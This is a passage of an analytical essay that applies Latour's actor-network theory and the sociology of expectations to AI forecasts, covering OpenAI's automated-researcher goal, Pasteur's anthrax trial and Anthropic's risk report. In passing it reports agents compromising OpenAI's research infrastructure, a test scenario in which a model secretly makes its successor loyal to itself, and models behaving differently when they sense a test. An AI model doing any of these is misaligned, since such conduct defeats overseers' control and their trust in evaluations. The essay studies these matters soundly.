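A critic could say that Latour confuses a thing's existence with people's interest in it. The delay to Anthropic's next model gives this criticism some support. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, is one of several journalists who wrote about the model because it was going to be late. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. The shares are in the company, not the model, and investors may have liked something else in Amodei's essay. Still, press attention and a company's share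 price can both rise on the day that its next model becomes further from completion.

Latour's own case supports the same conclusion. Pouchet wrote to Napoleon III to ask for his support for spontaneous generation, and Pasteur wrote to ask him for money. The emperor could fund experiments, but his opinion had no effect on what grew in the flasks.

Latour can reply that his lists include things as well as people, and that press coverage does not change how things behave. This is a good reply for projects that have reached testing. EDF's human supporters could not save its fuel cells when the catalysts failed, so anyone who had counted only the people would have badly misjudged the project.

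The reply is weaker for a machine that nobody has built. Anthropic's chips and data centers exist, but they could run a well-behaved model just as well as a badly behaved one. The most important nonhuman thing, the set of weights, does not exist yet and so cannot take part in any test. Counting nonhuman things also does not reliably separate the next model from the superintelligence, because Gould and Bostock's calculation ran on a computer too.

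It is more useful to ask what each thing contributes, using the comparison in Latour's definition of an actor between what happens with something and without it. If a fire destroyed the chips that Anthropic plans to use, the next model would arrive late or not at all. If a fire destroyed the computer that ran Gould and Bostock's calculation, superintelligence would presumably arrive on the same date, unless the calculation had led somebody to slow down. So the chips help to make the model, while the calculation mostly helps people learn about something. This comparison answers much of the critic's objection, but like Lifland's estimate of two to three days, it depends on a judgment about circumstances that have not arisen.

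### Would the finished model behave well?

The most important question for a risk assessor is how the model will behave once it is trained. Its list of associations now includes more than 100 extra people working on alignment and related projects. This is some evidence of how the model will behave, but only if she also believes that such work makes models safer and that the company is doing enough of it.

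People who agree about what Anthropic has done disagree about both points. Amodei writes that with the right choices the risks can be very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this "the operational excellence theory of alignment" and complains that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he doubts that the same approach will be good enough for superintelligence and thinks that even Anthropic's best practice falls far short. The two could fill in the table of the model's associations the same way and still expect very different things from the model.

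A longer list of resources would not settle their disagreement. If Anthropic starts pretraining in January, the model will gain chips, data, electricity and staff every week, and on Latour's scale it will become more real. These gains will not show whether the model is becoming more honest, because a project can have many resources however the finished model would tend to behave. The Claude models already in use are as real as any model can be, but Anthropic still has to test them to learn how they behave.

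## Can forecasts of AI be followed as actors?

EDF's forecast of an electric car changed how Renault spent its money, so the forecast was an actor in Latour's sense even though the car never arrived. A forecast about AI exists now, whatever happens to the system it describes, so a researcher can follow it in the same way.

### Looking at the future

Sociologists have studied forecasts in this way since the 1990s, in a field called the sociology of expectations. It grew partly out of actor-network studies. Callon, Law and Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of science and technology, edited the 1986 book containing Callon's chapter on the electric car. Rip later supervised Harro van Lente's doctoral thesis on technological promises.

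Nik Brown, Brian Rappert and Andrew Webster gave the field a slogan when they wrote in *Contested Futures* (2000) of moving "from looking into the future to looking at the future". *Future expectations*, a blog post that cites them, mentions that people in the 1950s looked forward to holidays on the Moon and electricity too cheap to meter. Someone looking into the future would have asked whether electricity was going to be that cheap, while someone looking at the future asks who promised it and what they gained by making the promise.

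*The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) introduced a collection of research on expectations. It treats an expectation as something people produce in the present, which can bring scientists, companies and funders together before there is a product. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) argue that new technologies depend so much on promises because investors have to keep paying for a treatment or a machine before it reaches the market, when nobody can yet show that it is useful.

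Many expectations never appear in a formal forecast. In *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations*, van Lente contrasts organized foresight exercises with the informal predictions that circulate wherever people develop technology. Carlsmith's report, which assigns probabilities to six steps, is a formal forecast. A chief executive's remark about 2028 may be much less careful and still affect more people's plans.

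### How a promise becomes a requirement

Van Lente and Rip described how a promise can come to direct research. One of their cases was membrane technology, which uses thin filters to separate substances such as salt and water. If chemists promise that membranes will clean industrial wastewater cheaply, and ministry officials find this credible, the officials put membranes on their agenda as something the country ought to develop.

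The promise then becomes a requirement. "Cheaply" becomes a target cost per liter, which the chemists have to meet because they said they could. To give them a chance, the ministry funds a protected space, a period in which their membranes do not have to compete with existing methods. Laboratory results support further promises, and the process can begin again.

Rivalry can lead people to act on a forecast even when they doubt it. Gordon Moore predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed the period to two years. Chip companies came to plan around his prediction, partly because each assumed its competitors would keep up. They published roadmaps listing what their suppliers had to achieve and by what year.

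Moore's prediction probably helped to bring about the progress it described, but that progress also depended on smaller transistors working. EDF's plan went through the same stages, with an agenda, technical targets and public money, until the catalysts failed. Someone who knew only that both promises had reached the stage of a protected space could not have told which one would succeed.

### Drexler's assemblers

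Nanotechnology is a closer parallel to AI. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler predicted *assemblers*, molecular machines that would build things by positioning reactive molecules one at a time. They could make almost anything, including copies of themselves. Drexler expected them to produce cheap goods and repair human cells, but warned that runaway copies might consume the living world and leave "gray goo".

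*Expectations and the Emergence of Nanotechnology* (Selin, 2007) traced how people talked about the field. Its usual definition, work at the scale of a billionth of a meter, was unexciting, and Selin found that speculative claims gave the field much of its appeal and legitimacy. Later, people applied the term to more immediate work so that the field could begin to produce results. The United States government launched a national program in 2000 and spent nearly half a billion dollars on it in the first year. Much of the work was on new materials and instruments rather than assemblers.

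Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, argued in 2001 that assemblers could not work. He said the tools for moving atoms would be made of atoms too, so they would be too thick to fit around a reaction, and the atoms being moved would stick to them. Drexler replied that his design did not pick up single atoms with fingers. He pointed to the ribosome, which builds proteins in living cells, as proof that molecular machines can position reactive molecules. Smalley objected that ribosomes work in water and cannot make materials like steel.

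*Bounding an emerging technology*, by Sarah Kaplan and Joanna Radin, treats the dispute as partly a contest over who could speak for nanotechnology, with consequences for funding and legislation. Granqvist and Laurila likewise found that communities in the American field used their framing of it to negotiate its boundaries and their own positions. A 2003 act of Congress ordered a study of "molecular self-assembly", which chemists already practiced, and avoided Drexler's term "molecular manufacturing". The study, published in 2006, concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how capable such manufacturing systems might become, and it recommended experiments.

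Forty years after Drexler's book, nobody has built a general-purpose assembler. His forecast helped create a field whose leaders then excluded the assembler from it. Another part of his program was more successful. In 1981 he had suggested designing new proteins as a first step toward molecular machinery, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins by computer.

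The lack of assemblers could mean that Smalley was right about the chemistry, or that too few people received money to find out. A record of who won the argument over funding is therefore a reason not to treat that lack as a fair test of Drexler's idea, but it does not show how a fair test would have ended.

### Fictions, hype and authority

Several researchers have recently studied forecasts of AI in similar ways. Belsunces's *Sociotechnical Fictions* uses actor-network theory as a framework and combines a literature review with short cases, including the metaverse, AI and the blood-testing company Theranos. A sociotechnical fiction is an imagined thing that people in science and technology use to help make it real. They present it as, for example, a scenario or a prototype, and often do not recognize it as fiction.

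Belsunces finds that such fictions make an unfamiliar technology understandable, excite curiosity, arouse hope or fear, and guide people's decisions. His examples include the legal fiction that a company is a person, which allows it to own property and sign contracts, so he does not use "fiction" to mean a falsehood. Latour calls every unfinished machine a fiction for a similar reason. But the category covers both Theranos, whose founder went to prison for defrauding investors, and projects that may work. An investor would most want to know which kind she was looking at, but both could cause the same excitement.

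A later paper by Belsunces Gonçalves, *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), analyzes statements and documents from people leading the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to perform any intellectual task a human can. It divides the uncertainties in them into those about the technology itself, such as what AGI is, what it is for and when it will arrive, and those about its effects on matters like the economy and government. It concludes that AGI is a case of "deep hype", in which the promised transformation of civilization is so far off that people can hardly check the promises. Unlike ordinary hype, which tends to end in disappointment, deep hype can keep attracting money because no deadline ever passes.

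The documents are better evidence for his account of what the leaders promised than for his account of why investors paid. By 2025 OpenAI also had a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, so someone could have invested because of the chatbot and ignored everything the company's leaders had written about civilization.

In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) closely read two essays from late 2024, one of about a thousand words by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and one of about ten thousand by Anthropic's Amodei. Barkett found that, despite their different styles, both writers disclaim or qualify the role of prophet and then make sweeping prophecies. They present AGI as the next stage of human progress and mention risks without narrowing their predictions. They also make their companies seem necessary to a good future while hardly mentioning them as businesses.

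Barkett argues that two competitors wrote so similarly at least partly because their companies occupy the same position. Two essays are weak evidence for this. Comparing them with essays by people who don't run a company would help, since any optimist writing about AI for a general audience might write the same way. Barkett acknowledges that a close reading cannot show whether the essays persuaded anyone, and sets aside whether the projections are accurate.

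Warnings can be studied the same way as promises. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared one text each from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of human extinction; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants faster development; and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which focuses on present harms. They argue that each outlook narrows the range of policies that seem reasonable. People who fear extinction favor central control, for instance, while those who want acceleration reject regulation. But this narrowing is a fault only if it rules out good policies, and whether it does depends on how dangerous AI is.

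### OpenAI's automated researcher

OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is less vague than the promises Belsunces describes, because it has a date and an earlier milestone. Altman announced it in a livestream on October 28, 2025. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028* (Bellan, 2025) notes that OpenAI completed its change into a public benefit corporation on the same day. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*, the timetable set out by the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was for a system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully autonomous researcher, able to run its own projects, by March 2028.

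In June 2026, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) put the automated researcher first in a list of three company goals. The wording was more cautious, with Altman and Pachocki saying they believed that by March 2028 OpenAI "may have a significant fraction of our research" done by AI systems working with its staff.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published that September, announced that by its own measurements the company had met the intern goal. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company restated the 2028 date and said the future system would work under human supervision. In the same week, Fortune (2026) said that future system could set its own research questions.

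The forecast's date has stayed the same, but what it predicts for that date has changed. Suppose that in March 2028 AI does 60% of OpenAI's research and people still choose every problem. The company would have succeeded by the June wording but failed by the October 2025 wording. Anyone betting on the forecast should first specify which version they mean.

Van Lente and Rip's sequence fits this case fairly well. The promise went to the top of the company's agenda within eight months. It also became a requirement, since OpenAI had to decide what counted as an intern and publish evidence that it had one. The company now wants to extend part of that requirement to its competitors, arguing that AI companies should have to report publicly on their progress toward *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI helps build its own successors.

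The researchers also have something like a protected space. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices, and AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays of activity for every human workday. But the protection was incomplete. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

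In August it put further restrictions on its new Astra model. Computing power for that class of model fell by 59% in a week, but researchers moved other work onto the freed chips, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Fortune reported in September that Pachocki, who had presented the timetable a year earlier, was calling for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

The effect of the date is harder to determine. Latour's comparison would require a second OpenAI that never announced a date. Anthropic is a rough substitute. Its 14-day wait would be pointless if its models did not help with research, so OpenAI would probably have automated some of its research without announcing a date. The milestone more clearly affected what OpenAI measured and when it published the results.

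Those results are more useful than the history of the announcement for judging whether OpenAI will succeed. The company published another set in November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. This is compatible with OpenAI's claim to have an intern, because its definition allows for human direction, but it suggests that the company still has a good deal to do before it has a researcher that can work alone.

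### A probability without a target

On November 25, 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, made a forecast about "minimal AGI", by which he means roughly an AI that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports that he called the 65% figure provisional and put the chance at over 50%.

Legg's figure is a forecast, not a goal for anyone to meet. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated this distinction in 1957 with a man shopping from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when his list says butter, he has made a mistake in his shopping. If the detective writes "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's record. OpenAI's goal is more like the shopping list, because the company can try to avoid a mismatch by working harder. Legg's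 probability is more like the detective's record, except that it is about events that have not happened yet.

In December 2009, the year before he co-founded DeepMind, Shane Legg wrote on his blog that his expected date for human-level AI was 2028. A researcher will find less to follow here than in a forecast with a budget or milestones attached, though that does not make it a worse forecast. The estimate may still have had effects, since such a belief is a good reason to start an AI company, and the company may have brought the date closer.

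The two forecasts also differ in what would show them to be wrong. OpenAI will have missed its goal if it has nothing resembling an automated researcher in March 2028. If minimal AGI has not arrived by then, that alone won't show that Legg's estimate was wrong, because he gave that outcome a 35% chance. An observer would need a fair number of his estimates to judge them.

### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

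A *performative forecast* is one that changes the outcome it describes. It is self-fulfilling if publishing it makes the outcome more likely and self-defeating if publishing it makes the outcome less likely. The sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the classic example of a self-fulfilling forecast in 1948. Depositors hear that a sound bank is about to fail, so they all withdraw their money, and the bank fails. For Merton, a self-fulfilling prophecy had to be false at the start. A warning of a traffic jam can be self-defeating if it persuades enough drivers to stay at home.

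It takes careful work to show that a forecast had such an effect. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie did this for economists' 1973 formula for pricing options, which are contracts to buy or sell shares at a fixed price. At first, prices on the Chicago options exchange differed considerably from the formula. Traders then began to carry sheets of prices calculated from it, and by the end of the decade the fit was very good. The fit worsened after the 1987 stock market crash and stayed worse. MacKenzie concluded that using the formula had helped to make it accurate, though trading had meanwhile become cheaper, which would have improved the fit anyway.

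OpenAI's date could be self-fulfilling, since the company can spend more money as March 2028 approaches. Carlsmith's forecast could be self-defeating if it persuades people to take precautions. If no catastrophe has happened by 2070, observers may not know whether he was mistaken or people listened to him.

This might seem to make an accurate public warning impossible, but it does not. Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability *p* that a certain kind of AI accident will happen this decade, and people take more care the higher her figure is. Let the actual chance be

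0.40 − 0.30*p*.

If a forecaster publishes a 40% chance of a harmful event, people take precautions and the chance falls to 28%, so her figure is too high. If she publishes 28%, they take fewer precautions and the chance is about 32%, so her figure is too low. If she publishes 31%, the chance is also about 31%, and her forecast is right even though people reacted to it. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that such a correct public prediction can exist. For a single probability, at least one always exists if the actual chance varies with the published figure without sudden jumps.

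The forecaster needs different evidence for the two numbers in the formula. The 0.30 measures how strongly people respond to warnings, and someone who had followed earlier forecasts through companies and ministries could help her estimate it. The 0.40 is the chance of an accident if she had told everyone there was no danger. It depends on what the machines would do and how people would run them without a warning, so she will not find it by tracing who read her report.

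### Forecasts as training data

Forecasts about AI can also affect AI systems directly. Companies train language models on huge amounts of internet text, including predictions that AI will deceive people or seize power. Some researchers worry that a model might learn from these predictions how an AI is supposed to behave. They call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by comparing four versions of a fairly small language model (6.9 billion parameters). They trained one on ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI and of sinister nonhuman minds such as HAL 9000, which removed about 9% of the main training text. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus artificial news articles, research papers and stories, which made up about 1% of the total. One version's artificial documents showed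 AI systems behaving badly when the stakes were high, and the other's showed them behaving well.

The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios and asked it to choose between two actions in each. One scenario, based on the forecast *AI 2027*, puts the model in charge of designing its successor. The model can make the successor follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The researchers held back the other 1,503 to see whether any effect would spread to new situations.

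| Training text | Misaligned choices in situations the documents covered | Misaligned choices in other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

This is a much cleaner comparison than anyone could make for OpenAI's date, because the researchers trained models with and without the text. The good examples had a large effect that carried over to the new situations, while the bad examples had a small effect that did not. A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so a score of 51% does not indicate a general preference for misbehaving.

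The drop from 45% to 31% in the filtered model is better evidence that existing writing about AI does some harm. It does not show how much of the harm comes from forecasts, because the filter also removed news reports, science fiction and much else.

All four models then went through the same *post-training*, the later stage that turns a model into a helpful assistant. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the one with good examples chose it 9% of the time. Even the model with bad examples did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for later training to correct. But the increase in misaligned choices persisted after post-training in some versions where they added the bad examples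 only late in the original training.

The models were much less capable than the best available, and the researchers trained each version only once. Choosing between two written answers is also very different from running a company's computers. The experiment therefore gives people who warn about AI some reason to think about where their writing ends up, but little reason to stop. Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI, and many of those examples described an AI that considered a harmful action and rejected it.

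### When the forecasters turn out to be right

Outside such cases, people can know a great deal about a forecast's effects without knowing whether it is true. Critics sometimes move from describing the effects to judging the truth. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) traces links between AI speculation, science fiction, religion and the interests of technology companies. He also writes that there is no reason to believe software built to pursue a set goal would make domination its ultimate purpose. That is a claim about software, and it needs the same support whether or not anyone profits from predicting the opposite.

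Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a range of forecasts with what happened over the following 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, expected much slower progress than occurred, and AI experts also underestimated progress. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, but their predictions for the next six months would have been fairly accurate if the period had been six to 18 months.

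Company leaders have an interest in raising expectations, yet on this record many of their forecasts were not far wrong. They may have known more than outsiders about what their laboratories were about to produce. They could also spend billions of dollars trying to make their predictions come true, which a superforecaster cannot do. Todd's comparison does not separate these explanations. The difference matters most for predictions about how an AI system will behave, because a company can buy more chips to meet a deadline but may not know how to make a model honest.

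## Can tests on today's AI support claims about later systems?

Forecasters who want evidence about a future AI system usually start with tests on present ones. They then have to assume that the results will also hold for a different model, in a different setting, at a later time. Latour had a theory of when such an assumption is safe, which he drew from a prediction Pasteur made about sheep in 1881.

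### The trial at Pouilly-le-Fort

*Give Me a Laboratory and I Will Raise the World* (Latour 1999, first published in 1983) follows Pasteur's team from the farm to the laboratory and back during their work on anthrax, which was killing sheep and cattle across France. Nobody could predict where the disease would appear next, and veterinarians blamed a mixture of soil, weather and farming methods.

The team began in a makeshift laboratory on a farm, where they learned what the veterinarians knew. For example, a field that had been safe for years could suddenly infect animals, and the team connected this with the long-lived spores of the anthrax bacillus. They took the bacillus to Paris, grew it without competing microbes and used it to cause small outbreaks whenever they wanted. They also learned to weaken microbes so that an animal given the weak form could survive the strong one.

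In the spring of 1881, Louis Pasteur and his colleagues tested their anthrax vaccine in public at a farm in Pouilly-le-Fort, southeast of Paris. They vaccinated 24 sheep, a goat and six cattle on May 5, and again with a stronger dose on May 17. They left another 24 sheep, a goat and four cattle unvaccinated. On May 31 they injected all 60 animals with virulent anthrax. Pasteur had announced that the vaccinated sheep would live and the others would die.

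When the visitors gathered on June 2, the unvaccinated goat and 21 of the unvaccinated sheep were dead. Two more unvaccinated sheep died in front of them, and the last one died that evening. The unvaccinated cattle had fevers and large swellings but survived. All the vaccinated animals were alive. One vaccinated ewe died soon afterward, but the veterinarians who examined her blamed the death of her fetus.

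The newspapers treated the result as a prophecy come true, and a friend of Pasteur's compared him to Apollo, the god of oracles. Latour thinks they overlooked how much of the laboratory Pasteur had brought to the farm. Pasteur could not leave the vaccinations to the farmers. He negotiated with the agricultural society over how many injections to give and who would umpire, and his assistants injected the animals on set dates and kept records. On May 31 they alternated between vaccinated and unvaccinated animals, so that both groups received the same culture. They gave it by syringe, as they would have done in Paris, whereas animals usually catch anthrax by grazing.

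Latour concludes that a result holds as far as people extend the conditions that produced it. "Scientific facts are like trains," he writes, "they do not work off their rails." After the trial, farmers all over France could use the vaccine if they followed a few laboratory practices, such as storing it properly and injecting it at the right intervals. Officials also had to count anthrax deaths so that people could tell whether the vaccine was working.

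### Which conditions matter?

In its modest form, this principle is a sensible warning against assuming that a laboratory result will hold everywhere. Latour also defends a much stronger version, in which scientists' predictions are always "postdictions or repetitions". He describes Pouilly-le-Fort as a public performance of something Pasteur had rehearsed many times.

In 1995 the historian Gerald Geison showed from Pasteur's notebooks that the team had used a vaccine weakened with potassium dichromate by Pasteur's assistant Charles Chamberland, while Pasteur let people believe he had weakened it himself with oxygen. Geison argued that the team's rehearsals did not justify such a confident prediction. If he was right, Pouilly-le-Fort was a real test that could have failed.

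The vaccine's later history also counts against the strong version. Over the next twelve years, veterinarians reported vaccinating more than three million sheep and losing about 1% of them, compared with an estimated 10% before. These sheep were exposed to the bacillus on ordinary farms, so the vaccine's success did not depend on injecting sheep with anthrax. No one had to extend the sheep's immune systems to new farms either, because every sheep already had one.

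Other conditions did matter. In 1882, veterinarians in Turin vaccinated some sheep and then injected them with blood from an animal that had died of anthrax, and the sheep died. Pasteur replied that the animal had been dead for more than a day, so its blood also contained other deadly bacteria. A defender of the principle could make it immune to criticism by blaming every failure on some missing condition. Pasteur's explanation was better because other researchers could check whether the other bacteria in old blood killed sheep.

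Latour says only that the farm had to change "in some crucial respects". Anyone using his principle to make predictions has to know which respects are crucial, and will learn this from evidence about microbes and sheep. That means knowing what a vaccinated sheep would tend to do in conditions nobody has tried yet.

### OpenAI's research agents

OpenAI's figures on its own research agents come from a much less controlled setting than Pasteur's farm. The company's researchers chose which tasks to give the agents. OpenAI then estimated how long each kind of task would have taken a person and how often the agents finished without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

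OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed what they delegated during those months. Such a change could raise the success rate a lot even if the agents didn't improve. Suppose agents succeed at 80% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If a fifth of the tasks are easy, the agents succeed 24% of the time overall. If researchers learn what agents are good at, and half the tasks they hand over are easy, the success rate rises to 45%.

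Changes in delegation are unlikely to explain the whole rise, since OpenAI released better models during the period. They could even hide some of the improvement, if researchers came to trust the agents and gave them harder work. But the two success rates are not enough to separate these effects; OpenAI would have to give its old and new agents the same tasks.

Latour's principle helps us judge how far the results extend. The agents' 79% success rate at checking training runs is fairly good evidence about how the next model will do the same job if the records and the people setting the task are similar. It is weaker evidence about the automated researcher OpenAI wants by March 2028. If that system runs its own projects, there may be no person to choose a suitable task or notice when an answer doesn't address the question.

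The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that some OpenAI researchers still complain about the agents' judgment. The company sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, and researchers credited those ideas to people. But they said OpenAI's coding agent had helped generate key insights for the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas.

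The principle also gives a reason not to rely too much on low scores. The agents' poor record at writing code to run finished models does not by itself show that people will keep doing this kind of work for a long time. Pasteur changed farms to suit his vaccine, and OpenAI can likewise change its research to suit its agents. It could divide large projects into smaller tasks, write automatic checks and keep better records. Agents might then do much more of the work, even if the models themselves improved very little.

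### Written tests and laboratory work

Researchers have tested AI in biology both on paper and in the laboratory. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that, in written tests, models outperform experts with PhDs at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory procedures and troubleshooting. Someone could easily infer that a beginner with access to such a model could work almost like an expert.

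In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helps beginners in practice. They had 153 novices work in a real laboratory and randomly assigned them to use either AI models from mid-2025 or only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed a core set of tasks. The difference was not significant.

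So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, but the plausible range ran from 0.7, which would mean that AI lowered the rate, to 2.6. The result is therefore good evidence against a very large benefit for these novices, but it does not rule out a smaller one.

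Latour's principle suggests why the written scores did not carry over to the laboratory, which lacked conditions that the written test supplied. Whoever writes a troubleshooting question has already noticed that something went wrong and described it clearly. A novice in the laboratory has to do both before the model can help, and then carry out its advice by hand.

This reasoning should apply to reassuring results as well as alarming ones. The trial's reassuring result comes from novices using models from mid-2025, and the best models of December 2026 are far more capable. An experienced scientist might also get more out of the same model because she would know what to ask. A forecaster who says that written tests do not establish what people can do in a laboratory should also accept that the trial does not establish what people will be able to do with later models.

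### What can a clean record rule out?

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic tried to draw a conclusion about catastrophic harm from many kinds of evidence. Part of the report concerns *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that its experience with earlier models made severe, undiscovered misalignment unlikely in the current ones.

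METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July. They thought this was mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

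METR's reason for considering today's models safe is that they are not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. That reason applies to later models only as long as they have the same limit, and Anthropic spends billions of dollars making its models more capable. Good alignment training would be a more durable reason, though the company would still have to show that it works on stronger models.

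A model that passes every test could still commit sabotage often once it is widely used. If a company runs a model through 3,000 independent tests and finds no sabotage, it can be 95% confident that the model sabotages fewer than about one run in 1,000. At a million uses a day, that still allows for up to about 1,000 acts of sabotage daily. The calculation holds only if customers use the model in much the same conditions as the tests.

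With AI, keeping the conditions the same may be impossible. A sheep's immune system works the same way whether or not journalists are watching, but a language model can pick up signs that it is in a test and behave differently. Anthropic acknowledged that this might be more common than it believed, and that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. More realistic tests help with the first problem but not the second, because a larger model may differ from its predecessors even when the test perfectly copies real use.

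It can be hard to tell whether even a present model has crossed a risk threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Judging whether a later model will cross such a threshold is likely to be harder.

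Before training each model, a company could write down how it expects the model to behave on a fixed set of tests, then compare its predictions with the results. If the predictions were accurate across several generations of models, people would have some reason to trust the company's prediction about the next one. They would have less reason if the next model was unusually large or trained in a new way.

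### Extending a trend

Many AI forecasters instead measure a series of models and assume that the pattern will continue, without having to know exactly which conditions produced it. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed this method for the research organization RAND, along with expert surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers directed and checked it.

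One widely used trend is the growth in METR's *time horizon*. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) estimated how long each of 170 tasks would take a person who knew the field but not the particular project, then gave the tasks to 12 leading models released between 2019 and 2025. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in about half of attempts. Over this period, the horizon of leading models doubled roughly every seven months.

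Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours in METR's evaluation of December 2025. Three doublings would bring it to 40 hours, a full working week. AI would reach that point in the autumn of 2027 if the horizon doubles every seven months, or around the end of 2026 if it doubles every four. The forecast therefore depends heavily on whether it uses the whole series or only the most recent and steepest part.

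It also depends on what an hour of work means. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents, using newer models than Opus 4.5, completed fewer than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. METR had timed people who were new to the project and would have been slower than a researcher who already knew it. It had also chosen tasks it could score, while much laboratory work is less clearly defined. Given these differences, OpenAI's result does not mean that AI had become worse.

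Latour would have called this a problem of *metrology*, the work of keeping units of measurement the same everywhere. He argued that laboratory results can be used elsewhere only because people maintain common standards of weight, length and time, and he cited an estimate that this work takes three times as much effort as science and technology themselves. AI laboratories all use the same clock hour, but no one maintains a standard hour of human research. A forecaster who applies a time horizon measured on METR's tasks to OpenAI's therefore has to convert it, and nobody has a reliable way to do that.

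Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities METR tracks are also getting harder to measure. One difficulty is that long tasks are expensive to time, since finding out whether a task takes an expert a month generally means paying an expert for a month.

Sarma and colleagues see strengths in extrapolation. It starts from observations, it has worked reasonably well for computer chips, and forecasters can compare several trends. But it cannot predict a sudden breakthrough or plateau. Developers may also train their models to do well on a popular test, which raises scores faster than the ability the test was meant to measure.

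### Who keeps a trend going?

A follower of Latour would ask what has to happen for each trend to continue. The answers differ a good deal.

| Trend | Pattern that Sarma and colleagues report | What would keep it going |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to train leading models | Four to six times as much each year since 2010 | Companies that pay for larger training runs, and cheaper chips |
| Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | From about 44% in 2020 to more than 86% by 2024 | Nothing can, because the scale ends at 100% |
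| Time horizon | Doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 | Larger training runs and better methods, plus people to time longer tasks |
| Scaling laws | A model's error falls by a steady fraction each time computing power or data doubles | Nobody pays for the relationship itself, but somebody has to pay to test it on larger models |

The trend in computing power fits the actor-network reading best, since it lasts only while people pay for it. Suppose the largest training run uses four times as much computing power each year, and the price of computing power halves every two years. The cost then rises about 2.8 times a year, so if the largest run costs $1 billion now, it would cost about $180 billion in five years. Someone who extends the trend five years is also predicting that a company will be able and willing to spend that much.

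Sarma and colleagues largely assume that investment and improvement will continue, but they note that technical problems, tighter credit, public opposition or regulation could end the boom. They also point out that the firms with the boldest forecasts are often the biggest spenders, so the spending is not independent evidence that the forecasts are right.

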